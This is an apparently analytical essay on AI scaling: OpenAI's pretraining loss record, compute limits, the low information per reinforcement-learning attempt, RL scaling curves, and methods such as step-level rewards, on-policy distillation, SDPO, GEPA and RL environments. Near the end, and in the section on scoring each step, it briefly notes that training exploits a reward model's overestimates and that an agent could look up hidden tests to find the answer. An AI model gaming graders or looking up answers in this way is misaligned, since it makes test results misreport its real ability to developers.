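OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, in February 2025, and many users were disappointed. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model. GPT-5 followed in August and, by Epoch's estimate, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Each earlier generation had used roughly 100 times as much as the one before, so GPT-5 would have needed about 1e27 FLOP to continue the pattern.

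A shortage of chips explains much of what led some commentators to conclude that scaling was dead. OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, by You's estimate. A training run of 1e27 FLOP would have occupied at least 200,000 of them for months, and OpenAI also needed chips to serve customers and run experiments. RL offered similar gains for a tiny fraction of the compute.

OpenAI could in principle have applied that RL to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that this would have required a lot of specially prepared data and a lot of testing, which is slower and more expensive on a larger model. OpenAI was short of time because Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding. GPT-4.5 was therefore a test of what more pretraining does without a matching amount of RL. The result counts against the idea that pretraining alone will produce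 a good coding agent, but it is little evidence of what a model of that size could do with both.

Grok 4 is a better test of compute alone, since it came from the largest known training run and xAI spent heavily on RL as well as pretraining. According to Transformer, evaluators didn't find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, which came from smaller runs. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked its competitors' algorithmic improvements and tried to make up for this with more chips.

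Larger models returned in 2026. You had not expected a new pretraining run of 1e27 FLOP until 2027, so if the outside estimates of 1.3e27 for this year's largest models are correct, it came early. Anthropic's Mythos models are larger than its Opus models and appear to have brought a jump in ability. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted the scores from METR's study of Anthropic and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, fits them quite well. We would expect such a jump if size still matters, but Anthropic presumably also improved its data and methods.

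### OpenAI's record of its pretraining loss

The most direct evidence about pretraining is OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, which gives the loss of 13 models the company has trained since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured each model's loss before any RL, on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training. The table adds the average probability (a geometric mean) that each loss implies for the correct next token.

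| Model | Loss | Average probability | What OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A more recent model | 0.76 | 47% | New results on open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

Small differences in loss compound over a long text. A model with a loss of 0.76 gives the next 100 tokens of code a probability about 3 million times higher than a model with a loss of 0.91 does.

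*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to these data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast, so pretraining is clearly still producing gains.

Pachocki also thinks surprising abilities come mainly from lower loss. GPT-3 could learn from examples in its context, and GPT-4 could reason step by step, before anyone trained them specifically to do so. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when the 0.76 model suddenly began to solve them. These cases support the view that scale produces abilities nobody designed, but they don't let us predict which ability comes next. Pachocki says he doesn't know what to expect at 0.68 to 0.70. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, points out that nobody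 predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Solving an open problem is also quite different from learning a company's habits over six months, since a mathematician can state the whole problem on a page.

The same data are good evidence that pretraining didn't cause most of the recent progress in agents. As Mowshowitz notes, the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. Yet METR's 50% time horizon grew about 60-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-5. On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, the score of OpenAI's best model rose from 147.5 in June 2025 to 155.1 in December, also before the loss began to fall quickly. Most of these gains must have come from RL, longer reasoning and better harnesses. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses, but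 GPT-5.5, which OpenAI built after another year of work on RL, is by far the better agent.

Compute still mattered, because RL and longer reasoning use a great deal of it. But agents improved when developers spent it on practising the right tasks.

OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the loss figures are corrected for this. If a new tokenizer cuts the same code into 10% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the code equally well will have a loss of 1.01 instead of 0.91. That increase is larger than the whole improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so some of the flat stretch could be an artefact. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, worries that the shape of the whole curve might be an artefact too. Mowshowitz doubts it, though OpenAI held out only a small amount of data. A developer can also lower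 a model's loss on code by putting more code in the training mix, without making the model better at anything else.

Loss has fallen more dramatically than agents have improved at real work. Agents completed more of OpenAI's own research tasks in October than in March. But Naam finds that from June to October, the length of the tasks they could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. If lower loss reliably made agents able to learn messy, unfamiliar work, these months should have been a good time to see it.

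### Separating compute from better algorithms

OpenAI plotted loss against time, so the drop in loss since February doesn't show what additional compute would achieve. Raschka would like to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Without it, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the drop came from larger runs and how much from better methods.

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and to a smaller extent to AI systems that helped with the work. A compatible explanation in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. On this account, it solved the problem around March 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and then used the chips it had acquired in the meantime for several larger runs. If that is correct, part of the acceleration is catching up,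 and the rate of the past few months won't last.

Converting the improvement into an equivalent amount of compute doesn't settle the matter either, because the result depends on the floor E, which OpenAI doesn't know. With α at 0.15, the drop from 0.91 to 0.76 is equivalent to about 7 times more compute if E is 0.3, and about 80 times more if E is 0.6. Since 1.3e27 FLOP is about 65 times GPT-4's training compute, a low floor would mean that OpenAI got much less from its extra compute than the power law predicts, and a high floor would mean that it got roughly what the law predicts. The exponent is also uncertain because it comes from experiments on different text.

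Researchers usually measure improvements in algorithms by how much they reduce the compute needed for a given result. Published estimates range from about 3x to 60x a year, mainly because they measure different things.

The 3x figure is for pretraining. It comes from a comparison of language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that as methods improved, the compute needed to reach the same loss halved about every eight months. The 60x figure measures how quickly cheaper models match a benchmark score that a more expensive model has already reached. It includes gains from better data, RL, and training small models on a larger model's outputs. A company at the frontier can't use that last method to get ahead, because the larger model doesn't exist yet.

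A yearly gain of 3x is therefore the safer number for estimating how far scaling can go, and it still makes a large difference. At recent growth rates, compute would take 3.7 years to reach 400 times the amount used for Grok 4, and a yearly gain of 3x would compound to about 58x over that time. Together, the two would be equivalent to 23,000 times the compute and would cut the reducible loss by about 78%, compared with 59% from the added compute alone.

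Even 3x a year is hard to attribute to algorithms alone. Some improvements help large models more than small ones, so the estimate depends on the size of the model tested. Finding improvements also takes compute, because developers run experiments to be confident in a method before committing months of chip time to it. Patel cites public estimates that OpenAI spends $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments.

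Sutskever, in his interview with Patel, argued that important ideas have often needed very little compute to develop. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, ran on two GPUs. The experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used no more than 64 GPUs. Patel pointed out that the transformer became standard only after researchers had tested it at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. A developer whose compute stopped growing could therefore still find good ideas, but would take longer to learn which of them work in a full-sized model.

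## Why reinforcement learning gets little from each attempt

RL accounts for much of the recent improvement in coding agents, but it required an enormous number of attempts. An agent may write hundreds of thousands of tokens on one task, and in the basic form of RL the only feedback is a pass or a fail.

### One training step

Suppose a developer wants a model to get better at fixing bugs. One of the training tasks is a date parser that crashes on 29 February, with a test that will pass once the bug is gone. A popular method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) works like this:

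1. The model attempts the task eight times from the same starting point. It picks its tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. A program runs the test on each result. Two attempts pass and score 1, and six fail and score 0.
3. The program subtracts the group's average score, 0.25, from each score. The result is the attempt's advantage, which is +0.75 for a pass and −0.25 for a failure.
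4. Training adjusts the weights to make every token in the passing attempts more likely and every token in the failing attempts less likely, in proportion to the advantage.

Leaving out some refinements, the adjustment is

change in weights ∝ Σᵢ Aᵢ Σₜ ∇ ln p(token t of attempt i)

where Aᵢ is the advantage of attempt i and ∇ ln p is the direction in which to move the weights to make that token more likely. Most versions also rescale the advantages and limit how far one step can move the model.

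Aᵢ is the same for every token in an attempt, so if a passing attempt opened three irrelevant files before it found the bug, training makes opening those files more likely too. This should average out, since irrelevant actions turn up in failures about as often as in passes, but only over many attempts. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) typically used 768 attempts for each adjustment of the weights, 16 at each of 48 problems. Of the 80 GPUs in such a run, 64 generated attempts and only 16 adjusted the weights.

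### At most one bit per attempt

In information theory, an outcome of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so a surprising result is more informative than an expected one. If an attempt passes with probability p, its result carries on average

H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

bits. At a pass rate of 1%, a pass carries 6.6 bits, but it happens only once in 100 attempts, and each failure carries about 0.014 bits. The average is 0.08. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) derives the maximum. The slope of H is log₂((1 − p)/p), which is zero only at a pass rate of 50%, where H is exactly 1 bit. Tasks that the model nearly always passes are therefore as uninformative as tasks it nearly always fails.

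Low pass rates cause a further problem for GRPO. If all eight attempts at the date parser fail, the average score is 0, every advantage is 0, and the task contributes nothing to the adjustment. The same happens if all eight pass. The chance that a group of G attempts contains both a pass and a failure is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Pass rate | Bits per attempt | Groups of 8 with both results | Groups of 16 with both results |
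|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 25% | 0.81 | 90% | 99% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 57% | 81% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 8% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.8% | 1.6% |

At a 1% pass rate, the developer has to generate about 13 groups of eight, or 104 attempts, to get one group that changes the weights. Larger groups are more likely to contain a pass, but they take proportionately more compute. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems without a single correct attempt are at the edge of the model's ability, where it most needs to learn something new. The basic method gets nothing from these problems, though developers have ways to get more out of them.

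Pretraining, by contrast, gives the model something to learn from at every token. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Toby Ord, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares the two. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, which is the most a model could learn from a token at the start of pretraining. The model soon gets better at guessing, and Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits for most of pretraining. At that rate, 10,000 tokens of text would provide about 30,000 bits, while an RL attempt of the same length provides at most one.

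A whole training run can provide little information. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics for 200 steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 attempts at each problem, or about 1.6 million attempts per run. If each attempt was scored only as right or wrong, the scores contained at most 1.6 million bits, or 200 kilobytes, about the size of a small photo.

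The models nonetheless got better at mathematics, so we shouldn't read too much into the number of bits. Ord lists several caveats. The bits are an upper limit on what a model could learn, and neither kind of training reaches it. A test result is also nearly always relevant to the task, while much of pretraining goes into predicting details such as the exact wording of a forum comment. And a score that gives partial credit can carry more than one bit. I would add that a pretrained model already has many of the skills it needs, so a few relevant bits may be enough to make it use them.

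### Why longer jobs make it worse

An engineer's jobs are long, and the longer a job is, the more tokens a single score covers. DeepSeek's R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on AIME, a US high-school mathematics contest, and about 23,000 after an update in May 2025. Ord guesses that OpenAI's o3 needed around 1 million output tokens for tasks that take a person an hour and a half. Training on those tasks with a pass/fail score would provide at most one bit per million tokens, about 3 million times less per token than pretraining.

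Longer jobs also make it harder to tell which steps caused the success or failure. Suppose an agent gets 99% of its steps right, and any wrong step ruins the job. It would pass 61% of jobs with 50 steps, 5% of jobs with 300 steps and 0.7% of jobs with 500 steps. A failed 300-step attempt would contain about three wrong steps on average, and training would also make the other 297 less likely. Real agents notice and undo many of their mistakes, so their pass rates fall more slowly, but longer jobs still tend to have both lower pass rates and more steps to evaluate.

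Long attempts also slow training, because attempts should come from a model with weights close to the current ones, which limits how much of the work can happen in parallel. If each step has to wait for its attempts to finish, 1,000 steps take a week with ten-minute attempts and 11 months with eight-hour attempts. Khatri and colleagues found that training still worked well with attempts up to eight steps out of date, which could shorten the 11 months to about six weeks. Allowing older attempts still doesn't help much when each one is a month-long project that yields one score.

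In the same experiments, raising the limit on an attempt from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens more than quadrupled the compute needed to achieve half of the eventual improvement, but it also led to a higher final score. When the limit cut short 10% to 15% of attempts, training usually became unstable and didn't recover by itself.

### Ord's estimate of what RL compute buys

In a second essay in October 2025, Ord looked at what extra RL had achieved in practice. His main evidence was a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both show AIME scores. One plots them against the compute used for RL, and the other against inference compute, which is what the finished model uses to answer. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Ord read off these values:

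| What increased 100-fold | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Inference compute | about 20% | about 80% |
| RL compute | about 33% | about 66% |

The RL curve is roughly half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% by RL would take four tenfold increases in compute (10,000x) instead of two (100x).

This depends somewhat on the shape of the curve. If it is a straight line, each tenfold increase in RL compute adds 16.5 points, so gaining 60 points would take about 4,300 times as much compute. If it is S-shaped, and so flatter near 0% and 100%, the same gain would take about 11,000 times as much. In a later OpenAI chart, 10,000 times more RL compute raised scores on another version of AIME from about 26% to 88%, which is broadly consistent with either curve.

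Ord also argues that RL helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning. Unlike training, which a company pays for once, longer reasoning adds to the cost of every use. He thinks RL itself is about to become expensive too. When RL used 1% as much compute as pretraining, a developer could do ten times as much RL and raise total training compute by only 9%. xAI's launch presentation suggested that Grok 4 used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. At that level, doing ten times as much RL would make the total 5.5 times as large.

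His boldest estimate is that a gain equivalent to a new GPT generation would take 1,000,000 times more RL compute. He assumes that 100 times more pretraining compute is worth about 1,000 times more inference compute, then converts the inference compute into RL compute. Both conversions are rough, and small errors in the exponents would greatly change the result, so I wouldn't rely much on it.

### Epoch AI's reply

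Epoch AI replied in February 2026 and agreed with much of this. When a model can already solve a task by thinking for longer, extra inference often seems a more efficient use of compute than extra RL. Inference may be even more efficient than Ord suggests, because his figures mostly leave out methods such as generating many answers and choosing the best. Epoch adds that RL also lets models do some tasks, including many of METR's, that the earlier model couldn't do with any amount of inference. But it does so largely by letting the model work productively for longer, and harder tasks often need more steps. The first models to manage a new kind of task will therefore be expensive to run.

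Epoch doubts that tasks stay expensive after a model first manages them. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million to reach the same score. Its tokens cost more, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months. Across tasks, Epoch estimates that the cost falls very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. At the tenfold rate, a job that first costs $50,000 would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that.

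Costs are falling because developers train small models on the reasoning of large ones and teach models to reason more concisely. Software also generates each token more cheaply, and new chips do more arithmetic per dollar. Epoch concedes that the fall may slow, because very small models may never make good general agents. Small models that imitate larger ones also seem more brittle, and they do disproportionately well on the benchmarks used to measure the trend.

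Epoch also objects that the evidence on RL is thin. Ord took his slopes from a few points on charts without numbers on the compute axis, and such slopes often depend on details that outsiders can't see. They also depend on the algorithm. Khatri and colleagues' best recipe improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO, although their experiments used much less compute than OpenAI's. At the time of o1 and o3, RL was a small part of the total cost, so OpenAI had little reason to make it efficient. Epoch expects that algorithms, and especially training tasks, have improved considerably since then. Developers have also put much of their effort into applying RL to new fields instead of pushing it as far as possible in mathematics and code. Epoch would therefore treat the 10,000x figure with caution.

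The charts lack compute figures, but the spacing on their logarithmic axes still shows how large a tenfold increase is. Ord can therefore reasonably claim that, in this one case, RL gained about half as many points per tenfold increase in compute as inference did. The charts don't show how much compute o1 started with or whether a newer training recipe would do better. Epoch's criticism is fair, but its reply doesn't include a labelled curve from a recent frontier model showing better returns. I think Ord is probably right that RL gains less than inference from the same increase in compute, but I doubt anyone outside the companies knows how large the gap is now.

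Low information per attempt doesn't explain the gap by itself, either. If RL were always 10,000 times less informative than pretraining, its curve would shift right on a logarithmic axis but stay just as steep. The curve flattens only if the disadvantage grows during training, which may happen because attempts get longer. While DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, the average attempt grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. If that is typical, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times more compute allows only 10 times more steps. This alone could halve the gain from each tenfold increase in compute.

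### Published scaling curves for RL

Some researchers, at Meta and at universities, have published RL curves with numbers on both axes. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find out how the pass rate R depends on RL compute C, and fitted

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling it would approach with unlimited training. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the pass rate rises. Most of the pass rates come from tests on 1,000 mathematics problems kept out of training.

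| Run | GPU-hours to half of the gain | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Model with 8 billion parameters | 2,500 | 61.0% |
| The same with attempts of up to 32,000 tokens | 11,300 | 64.5% |
| The same with larger batches | 10,900 | 64.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout, a larger sparse model | 4,200 | 71.0% |
| Mixed training on mathematics and code, scored on code | 1,700 | 61.5% |

The fitted ceilings are accurate to about two percentage points. A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run also closely matched the second half.

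According to the fitted curve, the first model in the table makes 90% of its total gain in 8,000 GPU-hours and 97% in 16,000. Further training with the same recipe on the same problems would add only the last 3%. But this ceiling isn't a limit of RL in general, because other choices raised it, including a larger model and longer attempts. In an earlier recipe, doing the arithmetic in the model's last layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%.

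*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) suggests that the data, the quality of the scoring program and context length can raise a model's maximum performance, while choices such as the number of attempts mostly affect how fast the model approaches that maximum. Tan and colleagues, in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), compared models of up to 72 billion parameters and found that the efficiency gains from larger models tend to level off. Their conclusions cover only mathematics and dense models.

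More recent work makes the ceilings look less certain. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on chess and concluded that runs that stop well before a ceiling can't reliably identify it, so they fitted a straight line against the logarithm of compute instead. Lower pretraining loss predicted better scores after RL, and models pretrained on more games also improved faster during RL. This suggests that more pretraining compute would make each RL attempt more useful. As the total compute budget grew, though, the best split moved towards RL, whose share rose from 5% to 32% for the smallest model.

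Cheng and colleagues tested both kinds of curve by training with almost twice the compute they had used to fit them. A model trained only on mathematics stayed close to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. Predictions were reliable for mathematics but much less so for coding and planning. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) predicted results accurately for up to 100 times more compute, but in two video games and without language models. They doubt that such laws exist for every environment. A developer therefore can't assume that a curve for contest mathematics also applies to week-long software projects.

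### New abilities or better use of old ones

Researchers also disagree about what a model gains from reinforcement learning. The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model's pass rate on a problem is p, its chance of solving that problem at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) argued that RL mostly makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce. Given enough attempts, the base model (the model before RL) matched or overtook the trained one, and its samples already included the trained model's lines of reasoning. The range of problems a model could solve often shrank during training.

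RL can raise a model's average score while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model passes one problem 1% of the time and another 0.5% of the time. With 1,024 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve both. If RL raises the pass rate on the first problem to 60% and reduces the rate on the second to zero, the average score on a single attempt rises from under 1% to 30%, but the model can now solve only one of the two problems.

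Cheng and colleagues saw this pattern most often, especially in mathematics, but also found the opposite. On a planning task called BoxNet, which the base model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. The trained model used fewer different strategies per question, 2.66 on average instead of 3.24, but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy found in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. In one coding problem, all of the base model's answers compared every pair directly, while 11 of the trained model's 16 answers used binary search, which is much faster.

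Sixteen answers are too few to conclude that the base model would never have used a strategy. A strategy it used 5% of the time would be absent from all 16 answers 44% of the time. In the chess experiments, RL strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred on easy puzzles. On hard puzzles, it sometimes brought out correct moves that had been almost absent, but it also reinforced wrong ones. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) examines hard competition problems by intervening on the base model, and its subtitle describes RL's contribution as "a few decisions the base model would not make".

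For long jobs, the distinction between learning new skills and improving existing ones may not matter much in practice. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL can create new abilities by improving small skills that the model then combines. Suppose a job has ten parts, and the base model gets each right 30% of the time. It would complete the whole job about 6 times in a million attempts, and would have only a 0.6% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts. If RL raises each part to 90%, the model completes the job 35% of the time. An employer would regard that as a new ability, even though the base model could already do each part some of the time.

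RL has to reward parts of a job, because if developers score only the complete job, the base model will rarely pass and training will rarely start. They therefore have to find easier tasks that exercise the same skills.

### Whether practice transfers to other tasks

Ord suspects that RL makes models very good at what they practise without making them much better at anything else. In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, he notes that DeepMind's game-playing systems reached superhuman level at Go but couldn't play tic-tac-toe against a child. Pretraining covers every subject people have written about, so larger models used to improve in areas their developers hadn't thought of. Ord expects fewer of these unexpected improvements from RL. Amodei expects RL to bring them too, if developers train on a wide enough variety of tasks.

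Experiments by Cheng and colleagues give some support to Ord. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. RL generally caused less forgetting than training on worked solutions, but didn't prevent it. When they added 5,000 coding problems to the Qwen model's training, it got better at coding but not at everything else.

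These small models were trained on a narrow range of tasks, so the results are only weak evidence about what happens after training on thousands of kinds of task, which is the case Amodei has in mind. They do show that a model's success in training doesn't reliably predict how it will do elsewhere. A company that wants an agent to work well with its own unusual deployment system would be unwise to assume that training on public repositories will be enough.

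## Methods that get more learning from each attempt

A failed attempt usually contains far more information than its score. When the date parser crashes, the computer prints the line that failed, and a good programmer could point to the step where the agent went wrong. Researchers have found several ways to use this information:

| Method | What the model learns from | What changes |
|---|---|---|
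| Basic RL | One score per attempt | Weights |
| Step-level rewards | A score for each step | Weights |
| On-policy distillation | A stronger model's rating of each token | Weights |
| Self-distillation from feedback | The model's own rating of each token, after it has read the error message | Weights |
| Reflective prompt rewriting | A written diagnosis of what went wrong | Instructions in the prompt |

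Developers can also keep basic RL and give the model more and better tasks to practise on.

### Scoring each step

Step-level rewards give each step of an attempt its own credit. One way to define them starts from V, the chance that the model will eventually pass if it continues from a given point. The reward for a step is V after the step minus V before it. Suppose the model passes the date parser task 25% of the time, and this attempt fails:

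| Step | V before | V after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens three unrelated files | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Finds the function that handles leap years | 25% | 60% | +0.35 |
| Changes the wrong condition and submits | 60% | 0% | −0.60 |

The rewards add up to −0.25, the advantage GRPO would have given every token in the attempt. Training with step-level rewards makes the bad edit less likely and finding the right function more likely.

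V is hard to estimate. A developer could run eight continuations from every point, but a 300-step job would need 2,400 of them. They would be half as long as the job on average, so scoring one attempt would take as much compute as making 1,200 new ones. Developers can instead train a second model to predict the scores, but its predictions are imperfect, and RL tends to exploit the overestimates. A step's value may also be unclear until much later, as when tidying up a module at step 40 makes step 200 easy.

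In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on programming problems to test the benefit of finer scores. Accuracy was highest when every possible next token had its own score, and lower when they averaged the scores into one number per attempt. Even the averaged version beat GRPO, so part of the gain came from finer scoring and the rest from the extra information used to produce the scores.

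### Ratings from a stronger model

In ordinary distillation, a small model (the student) learns to imitate solutions written by a larger one (the teacher). The student therefore never practises recovering from its own mistakes, because the teacher doesn't make them. On-policy distillation fixes this by letting the student make the attempt. The teacher then reads the attempt and computes how likely it would have been to write each token itself. The advantage of a token is

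A = ln p(teacher) − ln p(student)

If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher would have given it 5%, the advantage is −2.3, and training makes the token less likely.

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes an experiment on AIME, the mathematics contest. The student, Qwen3-8B-Base, scored 60% after training on 400,000 worked solutions. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, with four attempts at each of 77,000 problems, raised this to 70%. By the lab's estimate, reaching 70% with more worked solutions would have taken 9 to 30 times as much compute, depending on whether one counts the cost of generating them. That baseline is an extrapolation, but Alibaba's Qwen team measured a similar saving against RL:

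| Method, from a similar starting point | AIME 2024 score | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| RL | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

These figures exclude the cost of training the teacher, and a company whose model is already the best in its field may have no better teacher. On-policy distillation is therefore mainly a cheap way to give a model abilities that another model already has.

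It can also fail to penalize the later consequences of an early mistake, which matters for long jobs. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a student model wrongly answers a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The teacher penalizes the tokens that start the wrong line of reasoning but not the final answer, because that answer follows from the earlier tokens. If an agent chose the wrong design 200 steps ago, the teacher may similarly score each step that carries it out well. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a note on later experiments, describes the per-token signal as surprisingly brittle over long tasks. Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues write in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* that it remains unclear when such guidance helps or hurts.

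### Error messages as the teaching signal

Hübotter and colleagues' method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), doesn't need a stronger model. It relies on the fact that a model often recognizes a mistake once it has seen the consequences. For the date parser, it would work like this:

1. The model writes a fix, and the test fails with the message "day is out of range for month, line 41".
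2. The software adds this message to the original task, along with a successful attempt from the same group if there is one.
3. With this extra information in its context, the same model computes how likely it would now be to write each token of the failed fix.
4. Training moves the weights towards these new probabilities.

If the probability of the faulty token on line 41 falls from 60% to 10%, its advantage is ln(0.1/0.6), or about −1.8. Tokens that the message doesn't affect have advantages near zero. The model doesn't have to write anything new, so the method takes little extra compute.

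On 131 recent competitive programming problems, Qwen3-8B started at 27.9%. GRPO raised it to 41.2% and SDPO to 48.8%, and SDPO needed only a quarter as many attempts to match GRPO's final score. Hübotter and colleagues also varied the extra information:

| Information added to the task | Accuracy after 60 training steps |
|---|---|
| Error messages and other program output | 39.9% |
| A successful attempt by the same model | 42.6% |
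| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the attempt under review | 44.5% |

Error messages alone were therefore less useful than a successful attempt. But they can help when every attempt fails and GRPO learns nothing. On very hard problems, which the untrained model solved less than 3% of the time even with 64 attempts, SDPO found solutions with about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling needed.

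The method depends on the model understanding the feedback. SDPO did worse than GRPO with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, and its advantage grew with model size up to 8 billion. This suggests that it might work even better with frontier models, but *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) reports a discouraging result from applying SDPO to a 120-billion-parameter model writing fast code for graphics chips. The model scored 26.3% with feedback from running the code and 30.4% without it. However, the runs with feedback ranged from 19% to 36%, and the tasks already rewarded faster code with higher scores, so the feedback added less information. Written feedback clearly helps in some settings, but it doesn't reliably give a fourfold saving.

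### Rewriting the prompt instead of the weights

An agent can also learn from failures without changing its weights. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) does this by improving the instructions in the prompt. It runs the system on a few tasks and shows a language model the full record, including any error messages. That model diagnoses what went wrong and proposes new instructions. If the new instructions do better on the same tasks, GEPA tests them on a larger validation set and adds them to a pool. It keeps any prompt that is the best on at least one task, because the search tends to get stuck if it always builds on the prompt with the highest average score.

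The comparison with GRPO used Qwen3-8B and gave GRPO 24,000 attempts per benchmark:

| Benchmark | Start | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
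| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA scored 6 points higher on average with about a sixth of the attempts. The paper's headline figure of up to 35 times fewer attempts comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 attempts. GEPA used most of its attempts for validation and learned from only 79 to 737 per benchmark.

GRPO scored higher than GEPA on AIME, probably because the contest requires skill at long reasoning, which is hard to put into instructions. GEPA works best when the model could already do the task with a proper explanation. Much of what a new engineer learns can be explained this way, such as the order of steps in a deployment. Written lessons can also help a different model. Prompts that GEPA wrote for Qwen3-8B raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini by 9 points. But none of these benchmarks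 resembles a software project that lasts for weeks.

### Building better practice tasks

The other method is to improve the environments the model practises in. Each environment has a sealed copy of some software, a task, and a grader that scores the result. Examples in *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments* include a code repository with failing tests, a copy of Airbnb and an imitation of Excel. Dataconomy's *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (2025) describes an agent that practises buying socks in a simulated browser and loses points for choosing the wrong item.

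An engineer can make a coding environment from an old bug fix. The engineer restores the repository to the day before the fix, installs the right versions of its dependencies in a container, and writes a description of the bug. The engineer then checks that a test for the bug fails on the old code and passes on the fixed code. Finally, the engineer must hide the test and the repository's later history from the agent, which could otherwise look up the answer.

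Developers and their suppliers seldom publish prices, but labour alone makes good environments expensive. If a task takes an engineer ten hours at $100 an hour, 10,000 tasks cost $10 million. Automation can make tasks from public repositories much cheaper, but a realistic copy of a company's deployment system still needs people who know how such systems fail. Scale AI's *RL Environments* reports that environments make up nearly half of the company's new data projects, though as a vendor, Scale AI has an interest in presenting demand as strong.

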